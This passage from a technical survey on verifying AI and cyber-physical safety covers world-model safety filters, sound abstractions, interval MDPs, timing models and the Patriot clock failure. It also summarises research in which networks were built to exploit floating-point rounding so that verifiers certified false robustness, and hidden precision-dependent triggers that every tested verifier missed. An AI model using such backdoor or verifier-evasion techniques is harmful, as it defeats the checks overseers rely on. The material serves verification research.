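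They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. One filter used the latent state of the planner's world model, which was trained to predict the next latent state and recover the actions taken. This filter made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs. On average, the two scenes' latent states were almost identical, even though the encoder's input images showed the block. After safety labels were added to the world model's training, the filter still told apart only 10% of the pairs. With a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, it told apart 86%.

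Mootz and colleagues also set each filter's threshold with a statistical method that limits the share of unsafe actions the filter accepts, in this case to 2%. The filter on the planner's latent state met this target, accepting 1.8% of unsafe actions overall. But it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, compared with 2.9% for the filter with its own encoder. The 2% limit is an average over all hazards, so a filter can meet it and still miss much of one kind of hazard. The latent-state filter was also overcautious, refusing 30% of safe actions, while the other refused 16%. The planner reached 39% of its reachable goals with the latent-state filter and 72% with the other. These results come from one maze and one world model, so the figures may not carry over to other systems.

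A better encoder can recover only what is in the observations. Kim and colleagues studied cases where the observations lack the needed information. In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. When the filter used a world model trained on color images, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. When the model was trained on infrared images as well, the filter always lifted the pan. The color images removed an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheating, and the infrared images removed 80%. Yet a simple classifier using only color was right 87% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate how much a sensor reveals about safety.

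They then trained a third model, which received only color images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The color images still revealed little about the temperature, and the filter acted earlier and less consistently than the one with an infrared camera. The filter had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, without being able to detect when this was necessary.

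In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. To a camera, these are the same state until the rice comes out. In more than half of the cases where an action caused a spill, the color-only model had given a spill a probability below 20%. Kim and colleagues corrected this overconfidence by making the filter stricter. The stricter filter allowed a pour in 14% of trials with a full bottle and in only 18% with an empty one. With touch sensors added, the figures were 14% and 60%. The stricter color-only filter reduced spills, but the model still had no variable for whether the bottle was full, so the robot mostly refused to pour from empty bottles too.

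Gaps in the data can also hide a variable that the sensors could measure. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that trains mainly in one corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain no forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that a verifier mark such routes as uncertified, based on estimates of the learned abstraction's error, which the agent updates as it gathers data.

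### Looking for physical quantities in a latent state

A probe is a small model trained to predict a named quantity from a latent state, and it is one way to find out what the state contains. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports probe scores for a JEPA on a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. For the agent's location, a linear probe scored 0.974 and a nonlinear one 0.998, where 1 is perfect. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) looked at a wider range of quantities in models of the same kind and found that probes do not reliably recover all the variables that describe a robot's physical state. The two findings are compatible because an agent's location is visible in every image, which makes it one of the easier quantities to recover.

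A model can use a quantity even when a probe fails to find it. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained world models with different observations, prediction targets and time horizons. Predicting further ahead made position and velocity easier to recover. Air drag was hard to recover from the latent states with a linear probe, but the models' forecasts of gliding motion still depended on it systematically.

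Other researchers try to build physical quantities into the latent state. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* adds training objectives that tie latent states to the robot's measured state, and reports better recovery of physical quantities and better planning than earlier models. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) similarly aligns consecutive latent states with measurements. These methods give reviewers physical quantities they can read from the latent state, but only those that someone has decided to measure. Probes have the same limitation, because an engineer who never thinks of friction will not train a probe for it.

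A network can sometimes learn the true variables without being given them. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that one JEPA training method recovers the world's underlying variables up to a rotation if and only if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). A rotation can mix the variables. If the true variables were distance d and speed v on suitable scales, the learned ones could be 0.6d + 0.8v and 0.6v − 0.8d. Together these two numbers keep all the information, but neither is a speed. A variable that only records whether a road is wet or dry doesn't meet the Gaussian condition.

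*DSReg* (2026) aims for a stronger result, in which each learned variable equals one true variable apart from order and sign. It argues that no criterion based only on the variables' distribution can achieve this, because rotating a round Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that a JEPA can recover the individual variables, each up to an invertible change of scale, if the robot's actions change how those variables evolve in sufficiently varied ways. The proof also assumes that the observations lose no information about the state. The opaque bottle violates this assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to the kind of case in which a variable is likely to be missing.

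Individual coordinates may not need names. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that physically meaningful readouts matter more, since changing coordinates doesn't change the predictions. This seems right for safety, because one can compute distance and speed from the two mixed variables above and check for a collision as easily as before.

*world2vec* (2026) turns the idea into a test. If each physical state corresponds to exactly one latent state, the latent state is the physical state in other coordinates. The model is then faithful if encoding a later observation gives the same result as encoding an earlier one and letting the model predict forward. Engineers can compute both results from observations and actions, without knowing the physical state. But the test assumes the one-to-one correspondence and doesn't establish it. If all the recordings came from dry roads, an encoder that kept only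 distance and speed could pass, and so could the hand-written model of the braking car. The mismatch would appear only in recordings of braking on a wet road.

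## Discretization and abstraction: when a coarser model keeps the guarantee

Many verification tools need a finite list of states, but distance and speed can take infinitely many values. A modeler can divide the values into cells and treat each cell as one state. Suppose the cells are 5 m long and a car is cruising toward the obstacle at 20 m/s, in the cell that covers 25 to 30 m away. At the next check, a car that was at 29 m is still in that cell, while one that was at 26 m is in the cell below. Treating both positions as one state therefore breaks the rule that situations in one state must have the same possible next states. A safety proof needs only the weaker condition that the coarse model includes every step a car can take.

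### How to build a sound abstraction

A sound abstraction is a coarser model that meets this weaker condition relative to a finer model. Here the finer model is the original one, with exact distances and speeds. The modeler has to do the following:

1. Choose the coarse states and an abstraction relation, which records the coarse states that stand for each fine state. Every fine state needs at least one.
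2. Give the coarse model enough steps. If the finer model can go from x to x′, then from any coarse state that stands for x, the coarse model must be able to reach one that stands for x′.
3. Label bad states cautiously. If a fine state is a collision, every coarse state that stands for it must count as a collision too, even if it also stands for harmless states.

If a run of the finer model ends in a bad state, such as a collision, the coarse model has a matching run. That run starts in a state that represents the fine run's first state, matches each of its steps, and ends in a state that represents the collision and therefore counts as one. So if a verifier proves that no coarse run reaches a bad state, no fine run does either.

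Dalrymple and colleagues define the term in a footnote. They require that f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g, where f is the finer dynamics, g is the coarse dynamics, a is the abstraction relation, and each side reads from left to right. The left side means taking a step in the finer system and then finding the coarse states for the result. The right side means finding the coarse states first and then taking a step in the coarse model. Roughly, the right side must be able to produce everything that the left side can. When each fine state has exactly one coarse state, as with cells, this is the matching rule in the second item above. The footnote covers only the dynamics, so a safety guarantee also requires the cautious labels.

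### The car in 5 m cells

Suppose the car's sensor reports only which 5 m cell the car is in, where each cell includes its upper end, and the model represents each cell by its center. The model then treats a car in the cell from 25 to 30 m as being at 27.5 m. This is more than 27 m, so the program lets the car cruise. A car that is actually at 25.5 m cruises to 23.5 m before it brakes. Braking over 23.5 m lowers v² by 376, from 400 to 24, so the car hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s. Every car that starts farther away has only 23 to 25 m left when it first brakes, and it reaches the obstacle at up to 5.7 m/s.

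The model contains no such collision. A car at 27.5 m cruises to 25.5 m, which is in the same cell, so it counts as at 27.5 m again. The same happens in every cell, so the modeled car never gets closer. A verifier could use this model to prove that a car without brakes is safe. The model breaks the matching rule because a car at 25.5 m can move to the next cell, and the coarse model has no step for that.

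In a sound version, each cell represents all the points in it. A car cruising in the cell between 25 and 30 m can then enter the cell below, where no car has room to stop, so the program has to brake anywhere between 25 and 30 m. This raises the braking threshold from 27 m to 30 m, and the car brakes up to 3 m earlier than it needs to. It stops with 3 to 5 m to spare instead of 0 to 2 m, and this unneeded margin grows as the cells get coarser.

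A verifier might still reject this program. If the model tracks speed exactly but distance only by cell, a braking car near the bottom of one cell can cross into the next. The model doesn't record where in the new cell the car is, so at the next check the car could cross another boundary. After six checks, the modeled car could have reached the obstacle. A real car at this speed can't cover 25 m in 0.6 seconds, so the alarm is false, but a sound abstraction permits false alarms.

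The modeler can avoid this problem by dividing a different quantity into cells, the margin d − v²/16, which is the distance the car has beyond what it needs to stop. At 20 m/s the margin is d − 25, so the cells are the same as before while the car cruises. While the car brakes, the margin doesn't change, so the car stays in its cell and the proof succeeds. With cells of 1 m instead of 5 m, the program could also wait until 27 m again, but making the cells five times finer in each of six variables would multiply the number of states by more than 15,000. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in general terms, noting that a more abstract state space can make verification more tractable but predictions less accurate.

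The 5 m model is sound relative to the model with exact distances, which assumes that the brakes always deliver 8 m/s². On the wet road, where they deliver 5 m/s², a car that starts braking at 28 to 30 m hits the obstacle at 10 to 11 m/s. The extra braking distance was meant to allow for not knowing where in the cell the car is, not for rain. One can justify the exact-distance model as a sound abstraction of a still finer one, perhaps down to a model from physics, but no abstraction proof covers the step from the last model to the world.

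### Why "never" carries over and "eventually" may not

The argument above is about never reaching a bad state. Suppose instead that the obstacle is a loading dock and the car must eventually stop within 2 m of it. A modeler might count "stopped between 0 and 5 m" as success because some points in that cell are within 2 m. The coarse model then counts a run as successful even if the car stops 4 m away. To prevent this, the modeler must count a cell as good only if all its points are good, which is the opposite of the rule for bad cells.

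A car can also get stuck. The matching rule applies only to steps that the finer model takes, and a car whose engine dies at 40 m may take none. A coarse model in which every car reaches the dock would therefore still be a sound abstraction of the finer model, even though the stuck car never gets there. The safety guarantee still holds because the stuck car hits nothing.

Claims that the car *can* reach the dock are even less reliable, because the coarse model's run to the dock may include steps that no car can take.

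If good cells contain only good points and the finer model never gets stuck, a proof that every coarse run reaches the goal carries over to the finer model. But often no such proof exists. For example, a car cruising between 30 and 35 m may still be in that cell at the next check, so the coarse model has a run in which the car stays there forever. A real car that covers 2 m per check must leave the cell, so we can prove that it eventually brakes in the finer model but not in the coarse one.

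### Interval Markov decision processes

Some guarantees bound the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out, so they need an abstraction that handles probabilities. Suppose the brakes sometimes fail to grip at a check, and the car then cruises for another 0.1 seconds. The chance that they grip is 99% at 30 m but 95% at 25 m, so no single probability is right for the whole cell. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement* uses probability intervals instead, as do many later methods.

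 In an interval Markov decision process, each transition has a lowest and a highest probability, here 95% and 99% for gripping.

The verifier then lets an adversary pick, at every step, any probabilities within the intervals that add up to 1. The adversary's worst and best choices bound the chance of a collision. In the coarse model, one failure can take the car from the cell between 25 and 30 m to the cell below, where it can no longer stop, or leave it where it is, so the chance of a collision is between 0 and 5%. In the finer model, a car first tries to brake at 28 to 30 m and still has more than 26 m after one failure. It can collide only after two failures in a row, which have a chance of at most 0.25% if failures are independent. The coarse bounds are correct but loose, because the model doesn't record where in the cell the car is.

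Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, describe how to compute such intervals for a system whose next state depends on its current state, an action and a random disturbance. They divide the disturbance's range into pieces of known probability. For each piece, they compute every point the system could reach from anywhere in the current cell. The lowest probability of moving to a target cell is the total probability of the pieces whose reachable points all lie inside that cell, and the highest is the total for pieces with any reachable point inside it. They also round the unsafe region outward to cell boundaries and the goal region inward, as the labels for bad and good cells require.

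A sound result can still be useless. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) points out that one can always build a trivial abstraction in which every probability ranges from 0 to 1. Even carefully computed intervals allow behavior the system cannot produce. In an example from Gracia and Lahijanian, one fifth of the disturbances always carry the system into one of two neighboring cells. The system is not certain to enter either particular cell, so each has a lower bound of 0, and the adversary may assign 0 to both. Gracia and Lahijanian instead assign the one fifth to the pair of cells and let the adversary choose only between the two. They prove that this gives tighter bounds than intervals do for the same cells.

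These bounds are also relative to a finer model. Gracia and Lahijanian assume that the dynamics are known and that the disturbances are independent draws from a known distribution. If the brakes fail because they are wet, a second failure is almost certain after the first, and the 0.25% figure for the car is far too low. The looser 5% bound still holds, but only because it does not depend on a second chance to brake.

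When the dynamics are unknown, engineers can estimate the intervals from data. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this with probabilistic guarantees. For nonlinear systems, it assumes a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change when the current one changes slightly. A vehicle's dynamics have no such limit if the road turns from dry to icy at a sharp line, and samples from the dry part would not reveal the jump.

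### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The models so far have been coarser than the systems they describe, but neural network verifiers often use a model that is finer than the system. They treat a network as a function on real numbers, while computers run it on floating-point numbers, which are a finite set, and round the result of almost every operation. One rounded value stands in for a range, as each cell center did above.

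A tiny rounding error can change how the car in the Lean model behaves. The model's `step` function uses real numbers, and 25 braking steps of 0.8 m/s each bring the speed from 20 m/s to exactly 0. With the 64-bit floating-point numbers that most programming languages use, the same steps end at about −9 × 10⁻¹⁵ m/s, because 0.8 has no exact binary form. The test `s.v = 0` then fails, so the car brakes once more and rolls backward at 0.8 m/s.

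*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from neural networks. Over the real numbers, the function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to attack robustness proofs. An image classifier is robust at an image if no change to the pixels within a set limit alters its answer. They ran MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to prove robustness or produce a counterexample, on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

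They first dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it. Next, they used the verifier to find an altered image, within the permitted limit, for which the network's answer barely stayed the same. Finally, they randomly changed the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by at most 0.0000002, looking for an image on which rounding errors changed the answer. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the network's convolution layers, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the network misclassified although the verifier had certified that no such image existed. Each implementation failed at least once, and the one with the largest rounding errors failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

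CROWN, a more conservative verifier, did not certify any of the dimmed digits. Jia and Rinard then designed a network to mislead CROWN, and the attack worked on all five implementations. They warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger limit than the one claimed is not enough, because an attacker who controls the network can enlarge the rounding errors.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether caution protects a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. On three ordinary networks, his search found false certificates only for changes far too small to matter in practice, and none at the usual limits. He then added a million to each value in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic these two steps almost cancel, and the network's accuracy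 fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found a permitted change that altered the answer. When he modified the photograph network in the same way, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones because its model contains no rounding.

Murray's own certifier adds a bound on how far rounding can move the network's outputs. It correctly certifies nothing for the altered networks. For ordinary networks, the bound lowers the share of images that are both classified correctly and certified, from 95.4% to 95.2% for digits and from 36% to 17% for photographs. Measuring the network before deployment raises the photograph figure to 28%. The underlying theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not.

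Most other verifiers do not account for floating-point execution. Murray lists a few that do, mostly on small networks or with many certificates lost, while well-known tools such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou still assume real arithmetic. General software verifiers do model floating-point numbers, but when Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code, the tools averaged 11% correct verdicts and 3% wrong ones.

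Even a model that uses the right number format may not keep the guarantee. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 when computed from left to right, and in 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like this in a digit classifier as triggers. One network was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other, and all ten verifier configurations they tested missed the planted behavior. Another network had a trigger that depended on the order of addition. With one software library on a graphics processor, it was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them singly. Six of the ten configurations missed this trigger. Szász and colleagues expect any verifier that is sound for deployed networks to need strong assumptions about the hardware and software that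 run them.

One response is to make the choice of arithmetic an explicit parameter of the theorem. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does this by letting the user interpret a single Lean definition of a network over real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. George and colleagues state explicitly that the proofs do not cover the code that runs on graphics processors.

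### Error bounds for learned abstractions

A learned world model rarely matches every possible step, so it is seldom a sound abstraction in the strict sense. Developers can instead measure how far its predictions are from what happens. The error in a situation is the largest difference, over all sets of next states, between the model's probability and the true one. If the model's states determine whether a collision has occurred, the chance of a collision over n steps differs between the model and reality by at most n times the average error. This average is over the situations that the system meets while following the policy in question.

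The bound grows quickly with time. An hour of driving contains 36,000 checks, so keeping the total below 1% requires an average error below about 0.00000028. If each prediction is either right or wrong, an engineer would need almost 11 million independent checks, or about 300 hours of driving, with no mismatches to establish this with 95% confidence. But checks 0.1 seconds apart are not independent, and 300 hours in dry weather provide very little evidence about rain.

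As with the safety filters in the maze, an average can hide a concentrated error. If one check in a thousand in the data comes from a wet road, and the model is always wrong there and right elsewhere, its average error is 0.1%. On a rainy day, it is wrong at every check. A change of policy can have the same effect, because the new policy may visit places that were rare in the data.

According to Delgrange, current methods can learn world models with measurable abstraction error, but their error estimates are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state. The 2026 proposal for verifiable foundation world models would replace a single estimate with local ones, which would determine how far ahead the agent may plan and when it has to run the verifier again. Local estimates can't help where the model represents different situations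 as the same state, such as braking on wet and dry roads.

The proposal also builds on safe policy improvement, a method that keeps a set of world models that are consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. In unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a small world model as a program, and a probabilistic model checker would test it against the specification. The language model would then use the checker's counterexamples to revise the program. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, not a working system, and acknowledges that existing safe policy improvement methods need a lot of data and that the generated programs may be inconsistent.

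## Models of time

A modeler has to divide time as well as distance and speed. The braking car's model includes only the checks, which are 0.1 seconds apart, and leaves out the moments in between. This is harmless when checking whether the car hits the obstacle, because the car never moves backward, so if it is short of the obstacle at one check, it can't have hit it earlier. With a different specification, the same model of time can leave out an accident that happens between checks.

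*Modeling Time in Computing* (Furia, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2018) compares formal languages by how they represent time. Its taxonomy separates discrete from dense time, order from duration, and synchronous from asynchronous components, among other things. Each option involves an assumption about the world, which a modeler often adopts just by choosing a language.

### What each choice presumes

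Discrete time moves in separate steps, while in dense time there is always another moment between any two. Using discrete time means assuming that nothing relevant begins and ends within a step. Suppose a model moves a car at 20 m/s in steps of 0.5 seconds, from 100 m at one step to 110 m at the next, and a pedestrian crossing lies between 103 and 107 m. The real car is in the crossing from 0.15 to 0.35 seconds after the first step, but the model never places it there. A verifier could therefore prove that the car and a pedestrian are never in the crossing together, however many pedestrians there are. With 10 m steps and a 4 m crossing, the model would miss the car for 60% of starting positions. Steps of 0.2 seconds would always place a car moving at 20 m/s in the crossing at least once, but could still miss one moving at 21 m/s.

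The modeler could instead keep the long steps but have each one describe an interval rather than a point in time. During the step from 100 to 110 m, the car then counts as occupying every position in between, including the crossing. This is a cautious choice, because the model keeps the car in the crossing for 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2, and a verifier may report a conflict with a pedestrian who had already left.

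Even the choice of time unit can change what a requirement means. Furia and colleagues give the example of a requirement that an employee who works in a given month gets her salary that month. If the modeler switches from months to days and changes only the word, she gets a month's salary every day she works.

Some languages express only the order of events. In such a language one can prove that braking follows a reading of 27 m or less, but a delay of one time unit looks the same as a delay of 100.

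Many models also let transitions take no time. Furia and colleagues mention pressing a button, whose duration rarely matters. In the car's model, the brakes grip at the instant of the check. If real brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 4 m and starts braking 21 to 23 m from the obstacle instead of 25 to 27 m. Braking over 23 m lowers v² from 400 to 32, and braking over 21 m lowers it to 64, so the car hits the obstacle at 5.7 to 8.0 m/s, wherever it started. A threshold of 31 m would have allowed for the delay. The axiom that the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² is still true, and the model has no delay variable that a reviewer could question.

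Engineers often describe a digital circuit by a table of its stable states and ignore the short period in which its signals settle. This simplification is safe only if the circuit settles faster than its inputs change, which designers usually ensure by adding a clock. Furia and colleagues give an example of a circuit whose inputs change again before its signals have settled, so its behavior departs from the table.

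A transition in a state machine is normally atomic, meaning that nothing can interrupt it. Harel and colleagues list atomicity among the sources of hidden assumptions, because real transitions pass through interim states that may need attention. For example, suppose two cars reach an intersection, and each looks for other traffic and enters if it sees none. If looking and entering form one atomic transition, and the cars take turns, the second car always sees the first, and a verifier can prove that they never meet. Real drivers can both look before either enters, see an empty intersection, and then both drive in.

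Planners usually treat picking up an object as one atomic action. Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, describes a robot that must first calibrate its arm. Calibration moves the arm around, so the robot must not do it near an obstacle. If the calibration is hidden inside the action "pick up", the plan omits this movement, and the robot might start calibrating only after it reaches the table. Hofmann instead models the robot's hardware with its own states and timing constraints, then adapts the plan to them.

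Components can change state in lockstep, at the same ticks, or independently. Lockstep assumes a shared clock. In the car's model, the sensor measures the distance at the moment the program checks it. If the sensor runs on its own 0.1-second cycle, a reading can be almost 0.1 seconds old, and the car may have moved nearly 2 m since it was taken. Braking can then start only 23 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at up to 5.7 m/s. Widely distributed systems may have no shared "now". Furia and colleagues point out that because local times differ, there is no clear moment at which the worldwide stock market is closed.

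In the model, the car's program also takes no time to compute. If it actually needs 0.1 seconds to recognize the obstacle in a camera image, the car travels another 2 m before it brakes. Slow brakes, an old reading and slow image processing can together lengthen the stopping distance by up to 8 m, and the car can then hit the obstacle at 11.3 m/s.

### When a discrete-time proof carries over

Verification is much easier in discrete time, so researchers have asked when a discrete-time proof also holds in dense time. *What good are digital clocks?* (Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli, 1992) gave an answer now known as digitization. *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics* (Misra, 2018) summarizes that result and later ones.

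A run is here a list of states, each with the time at which it occurs. To digitize a run, one picks a threshold between 0 and 1, rounds each time down if its fractional part is at most the threshold, and rounds it up otherwise. The proof carries over under two conditions:

1. Whenever the system can produce a run, it can also produce every rounded version of that run.
2. If every rounded version of a run satisfies the specification, so does the run itself.

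Suppose both conditions hold and a run with real-valued times violates the specification. By the second condition, one of its rounded versions also violates it. By the first, the system can produce that version, so checking whole-number times is enough to find a violation.

Rounding keeps every state, whereas the model with 0.5-second steps let the car jump over the crossing. With 0.5 seconds as the unit, the car enters the crossing at 0.3 units and leaves at 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 rounds these times to 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.8 rounds both to 0. Either way, the rounded run still contains the state "in the crossing", if only for an instant. Digitization therefore does not justify the model with 0.5-second steps, which sampled the car's position at fixed times and discarded the states in between.

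Closed timed automata are among the systems that qualify. A timed automaton is a finite state machine with clocks, whose transitions have conditions such as "at least 2 units since the last reset". In a closed one, the conditions use only "at least" or "at most" with a whole number, never "more than" or "less than". These conditions still hold after rounding because all times in a run are rounded using the same threshold. For example, two events that are 2 to 3 units apart are still 2 to 3 units apart after rounding.

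A discrete-time model may not preserve strict timing conditions. If a fault always occurs more than 0 and less than 1 unit after a command, it cannot occur at a whole-number time. The discrete model therefore contains no fault, and a verifier can prove that none ever occurs. Saha, Misra and Roy (2018), in *A Simplification of a Real-Time Verification Problem*, exclude this case from their digitization result by requiring that the waiting time before a process's next event not be restricted to values strictly between 0 and 1. A modeler can usually repair a strict condition by changing "less than 1" to "at most 1", but this adds runs and so can cause false alarms.

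Among specifications, Misra lists qualitative properties, which depend only on the order of states, such as that a car and a pedestrian are never in the crossing together. Timed properties also qualify if they require a condition to hold throughout a stated period or a response to follow within a stated time. The method does not directly cover claims about what remains possible, such as that the driver can always stop.

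In *Revisiting Digitization, Robustness, and Decidability for Timed Automata*, Ouaknine and Worrell proved that an algorithm can check the first condition for any timed automaton. No algorithm can check the second for every specification written as a timed automaton, although the most common specifications meet it.

These results don't apply to the braking car as it stands, because its distance and speed are not clocks. A clock in a timed automaton always advances at the same rate. Dense time also assumes that the system can distinguish moments with infinite precision. One proposed remedy accepts a run only if the automaton also accepts runs whose timing differs very slightly. Ouaknine and Worrell found that this more realistic interpretation is harder to automate and almost impossible to combine with digitization.

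### When time stops in the model

A model can also keep time from advancing past a certain point. Suppose a car without brakes is 40 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, and the model's only transition moves the car half the remaining distance. The first step takes 1 second and leaves 20 m, the next takes half a second and leaves 10 m, and so on. Each step is true of the real car, which hits the obstacle after 2 seconds. But the steps add up to 2 seconds only if there are infinitely many of them. After any finite number, some distance remains, so a verifier can prove that the car never hits the obstacle.

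Runs like this, in which time never gets past some moment, show Zeno behavior. They can also arise when transitions take no time, since infinitely many can then happen at one instant. A safety property can hold in such a model only because its runs never reach the time at which a violation would occur.

Time can also stop because no transition is possible. Suppose a modeler forbids the car to keep cruising at a distance of 27 m or less, and by mistake allows braking only below 15 m/s. A car that reaches 27 m at 20 m/s can neither cruise nor brake. The run ends there without a collision, while a real car would keep going.

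Saha and colleagues found a similar fault in a published model of a railroad-crossing controller. In models of this type, each process has a time at which it will next act, and the clock jumps to the earliest of these. A process waiting for a signal must therefore be due later than the process that sends it. Otherwise the clock stops when the waiting process is due, because that process can't act without the signal, and the clock never reaches the time at which the sender would act. The published model did not set these times precisely enough, so it could deadlock. A safety proof for such a model does not cover the time after the deadlock.

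The meaning of a deadline can be ambiguous. In timed Petri nets, which are diagrams of transitions with earliest and latest times, a transition must happen by its latest time under one reading, but under another it may miss that time and then can never happen. Two engineers could therefore disagree about whether the car in the same diagram ever brakes. Furia and colleagues report arguments for both readings.

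Modelers can prevent Zeno behavior in advance, for instance by forbidding transitions that take no time, or check the finished model for it. Many definitions of timed automata exclude runs in which time stays bounded. This doesn't fix the model of the car without brakes, because time stays bounded in all its runs. Excluding them leaves no runs, so every safety property holds trivially. Furia and colleagues see an advantage in checking afterward, because oscillations that speed up without limit in a model may indicate instability in the real system.

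### The Patriot failure

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot missile battery was supposed to defend the area but never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

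The Patriot missile battery's computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert this count to seconds, using registers that held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that one tenth has no finite binary form, so the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about a millionth. The battery had been running for over 100 hours. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and the error grows to 0.3433 seconds.

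The radar processed only the range gate, a small area around the missile's predicted position. According to GAO, the gate had shifted 687 m from the missile. A shift of about 137 m, which took 20 hours, was enough for the radar to lose a Scud.

Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by a millionth, the difference between them is also wrong by only a millionth. The error mattered because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast missiles but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The system then had, in effect, two clocks that its designers treated as one, and the program subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole 0.3433-second error in the result.

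The assumption about running time was that nobody would run a battery for more than a few hours without a restart, which set the clock back to zero. The Army had designed the Patriot to move often so that Soviet forces in Europe would not detect it, but in the Gulf War batteries mostly stayed in one place. Harel and colleagues add that the assumption could also have been about speed, since the shift grows with the target's speed. The original targets were aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, while Scuds flew at about Mach 5.

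Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed a 20 percent shift of the gate after 8 hours. Army officials believed that other users did not run their systems for that long, but they corrected the software anyway. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have kept the shift small. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Even an earlier delivery might not have saved the barracks, because there were serious doubts, as Skeel notes, about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

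A proof about a single interception could easily have missed the Patriot's clock error. Furia and colleagues point out that a model of anti-lock brakes can safely be limited to 60 seconds, because a car stops within a few seconds. Nothing carries over from one stop to the next. The Patriot's clock error did carry over, so a model that started the clock at zero and covered one minute would have contained a shift of only about 10 cm.

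### Time steps in AI world models

The definition of guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't state how long a step of the world model lasts, so the developer chooses the duration. The definition also has the system and the world take turns, as if nothing in the world changed while the system computed its next action.

The frame rate sets the shortest time step for a model that learns from video. A saw blade that turns ten times a second is at the same angle in every frame of a video with ten frames a second. If the exposure is short, the blade looks still, and the training data contains no evidence that it is turning.

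The action interval determines how often the system can respond. Some systems repeat each chosen action for several frames to save computation. If the braking car's program decides only at every fourth check, the car travels 8 m between decisions and starts braking 19 to 27 m from the obstacle. For three quarters of starting positions, braking starts less than 25 m away, which is too late to stop, and the car can hit the obstacle at up to 9.8 m/s. A proof for 0.1-second decisions doesn't cover this program, even though the code that compares the distance with 27 m is the same.

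The prediction horizon is how far ahead the model predicts. Suppose the car brakes only when the model predicts that continuing at its current speed would cause a collision within the horizon. With a horizon of ten steps, or 1 second, the car starts braking 18 to 20 m from the obstacle and hits it at 8.9 to 10.6 m/s. Every prediction was correct, but the model predicted the collision too late for the car to stop. At 20 m/s the car needs a horizon of at least 14 steps to avoid the collision.

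How far ahead a model is trained to predict also affects what it learns. When the car brakes, it travels only 1.5 cm farther in one step on the wet road than on the dry one, so a model that predicts position one step ahead can ignore the difference with little added error. Over a full second, the gap grows to 1.5 m. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that predicting further ahead made position and velocity easier to recover.

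Errors can also accumulate over more steps in longer predictions. Delgrange therefore proposes using estimates of the model's local error to limit how far ahead the agent may plan, but a shorter horizon then has to change how the agent behaves. If the estimates let the car plan only 1 second ahead, it has to drive at 14.4 m/s or less to be sure of stopping in time.

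## Causal channels left out of the model

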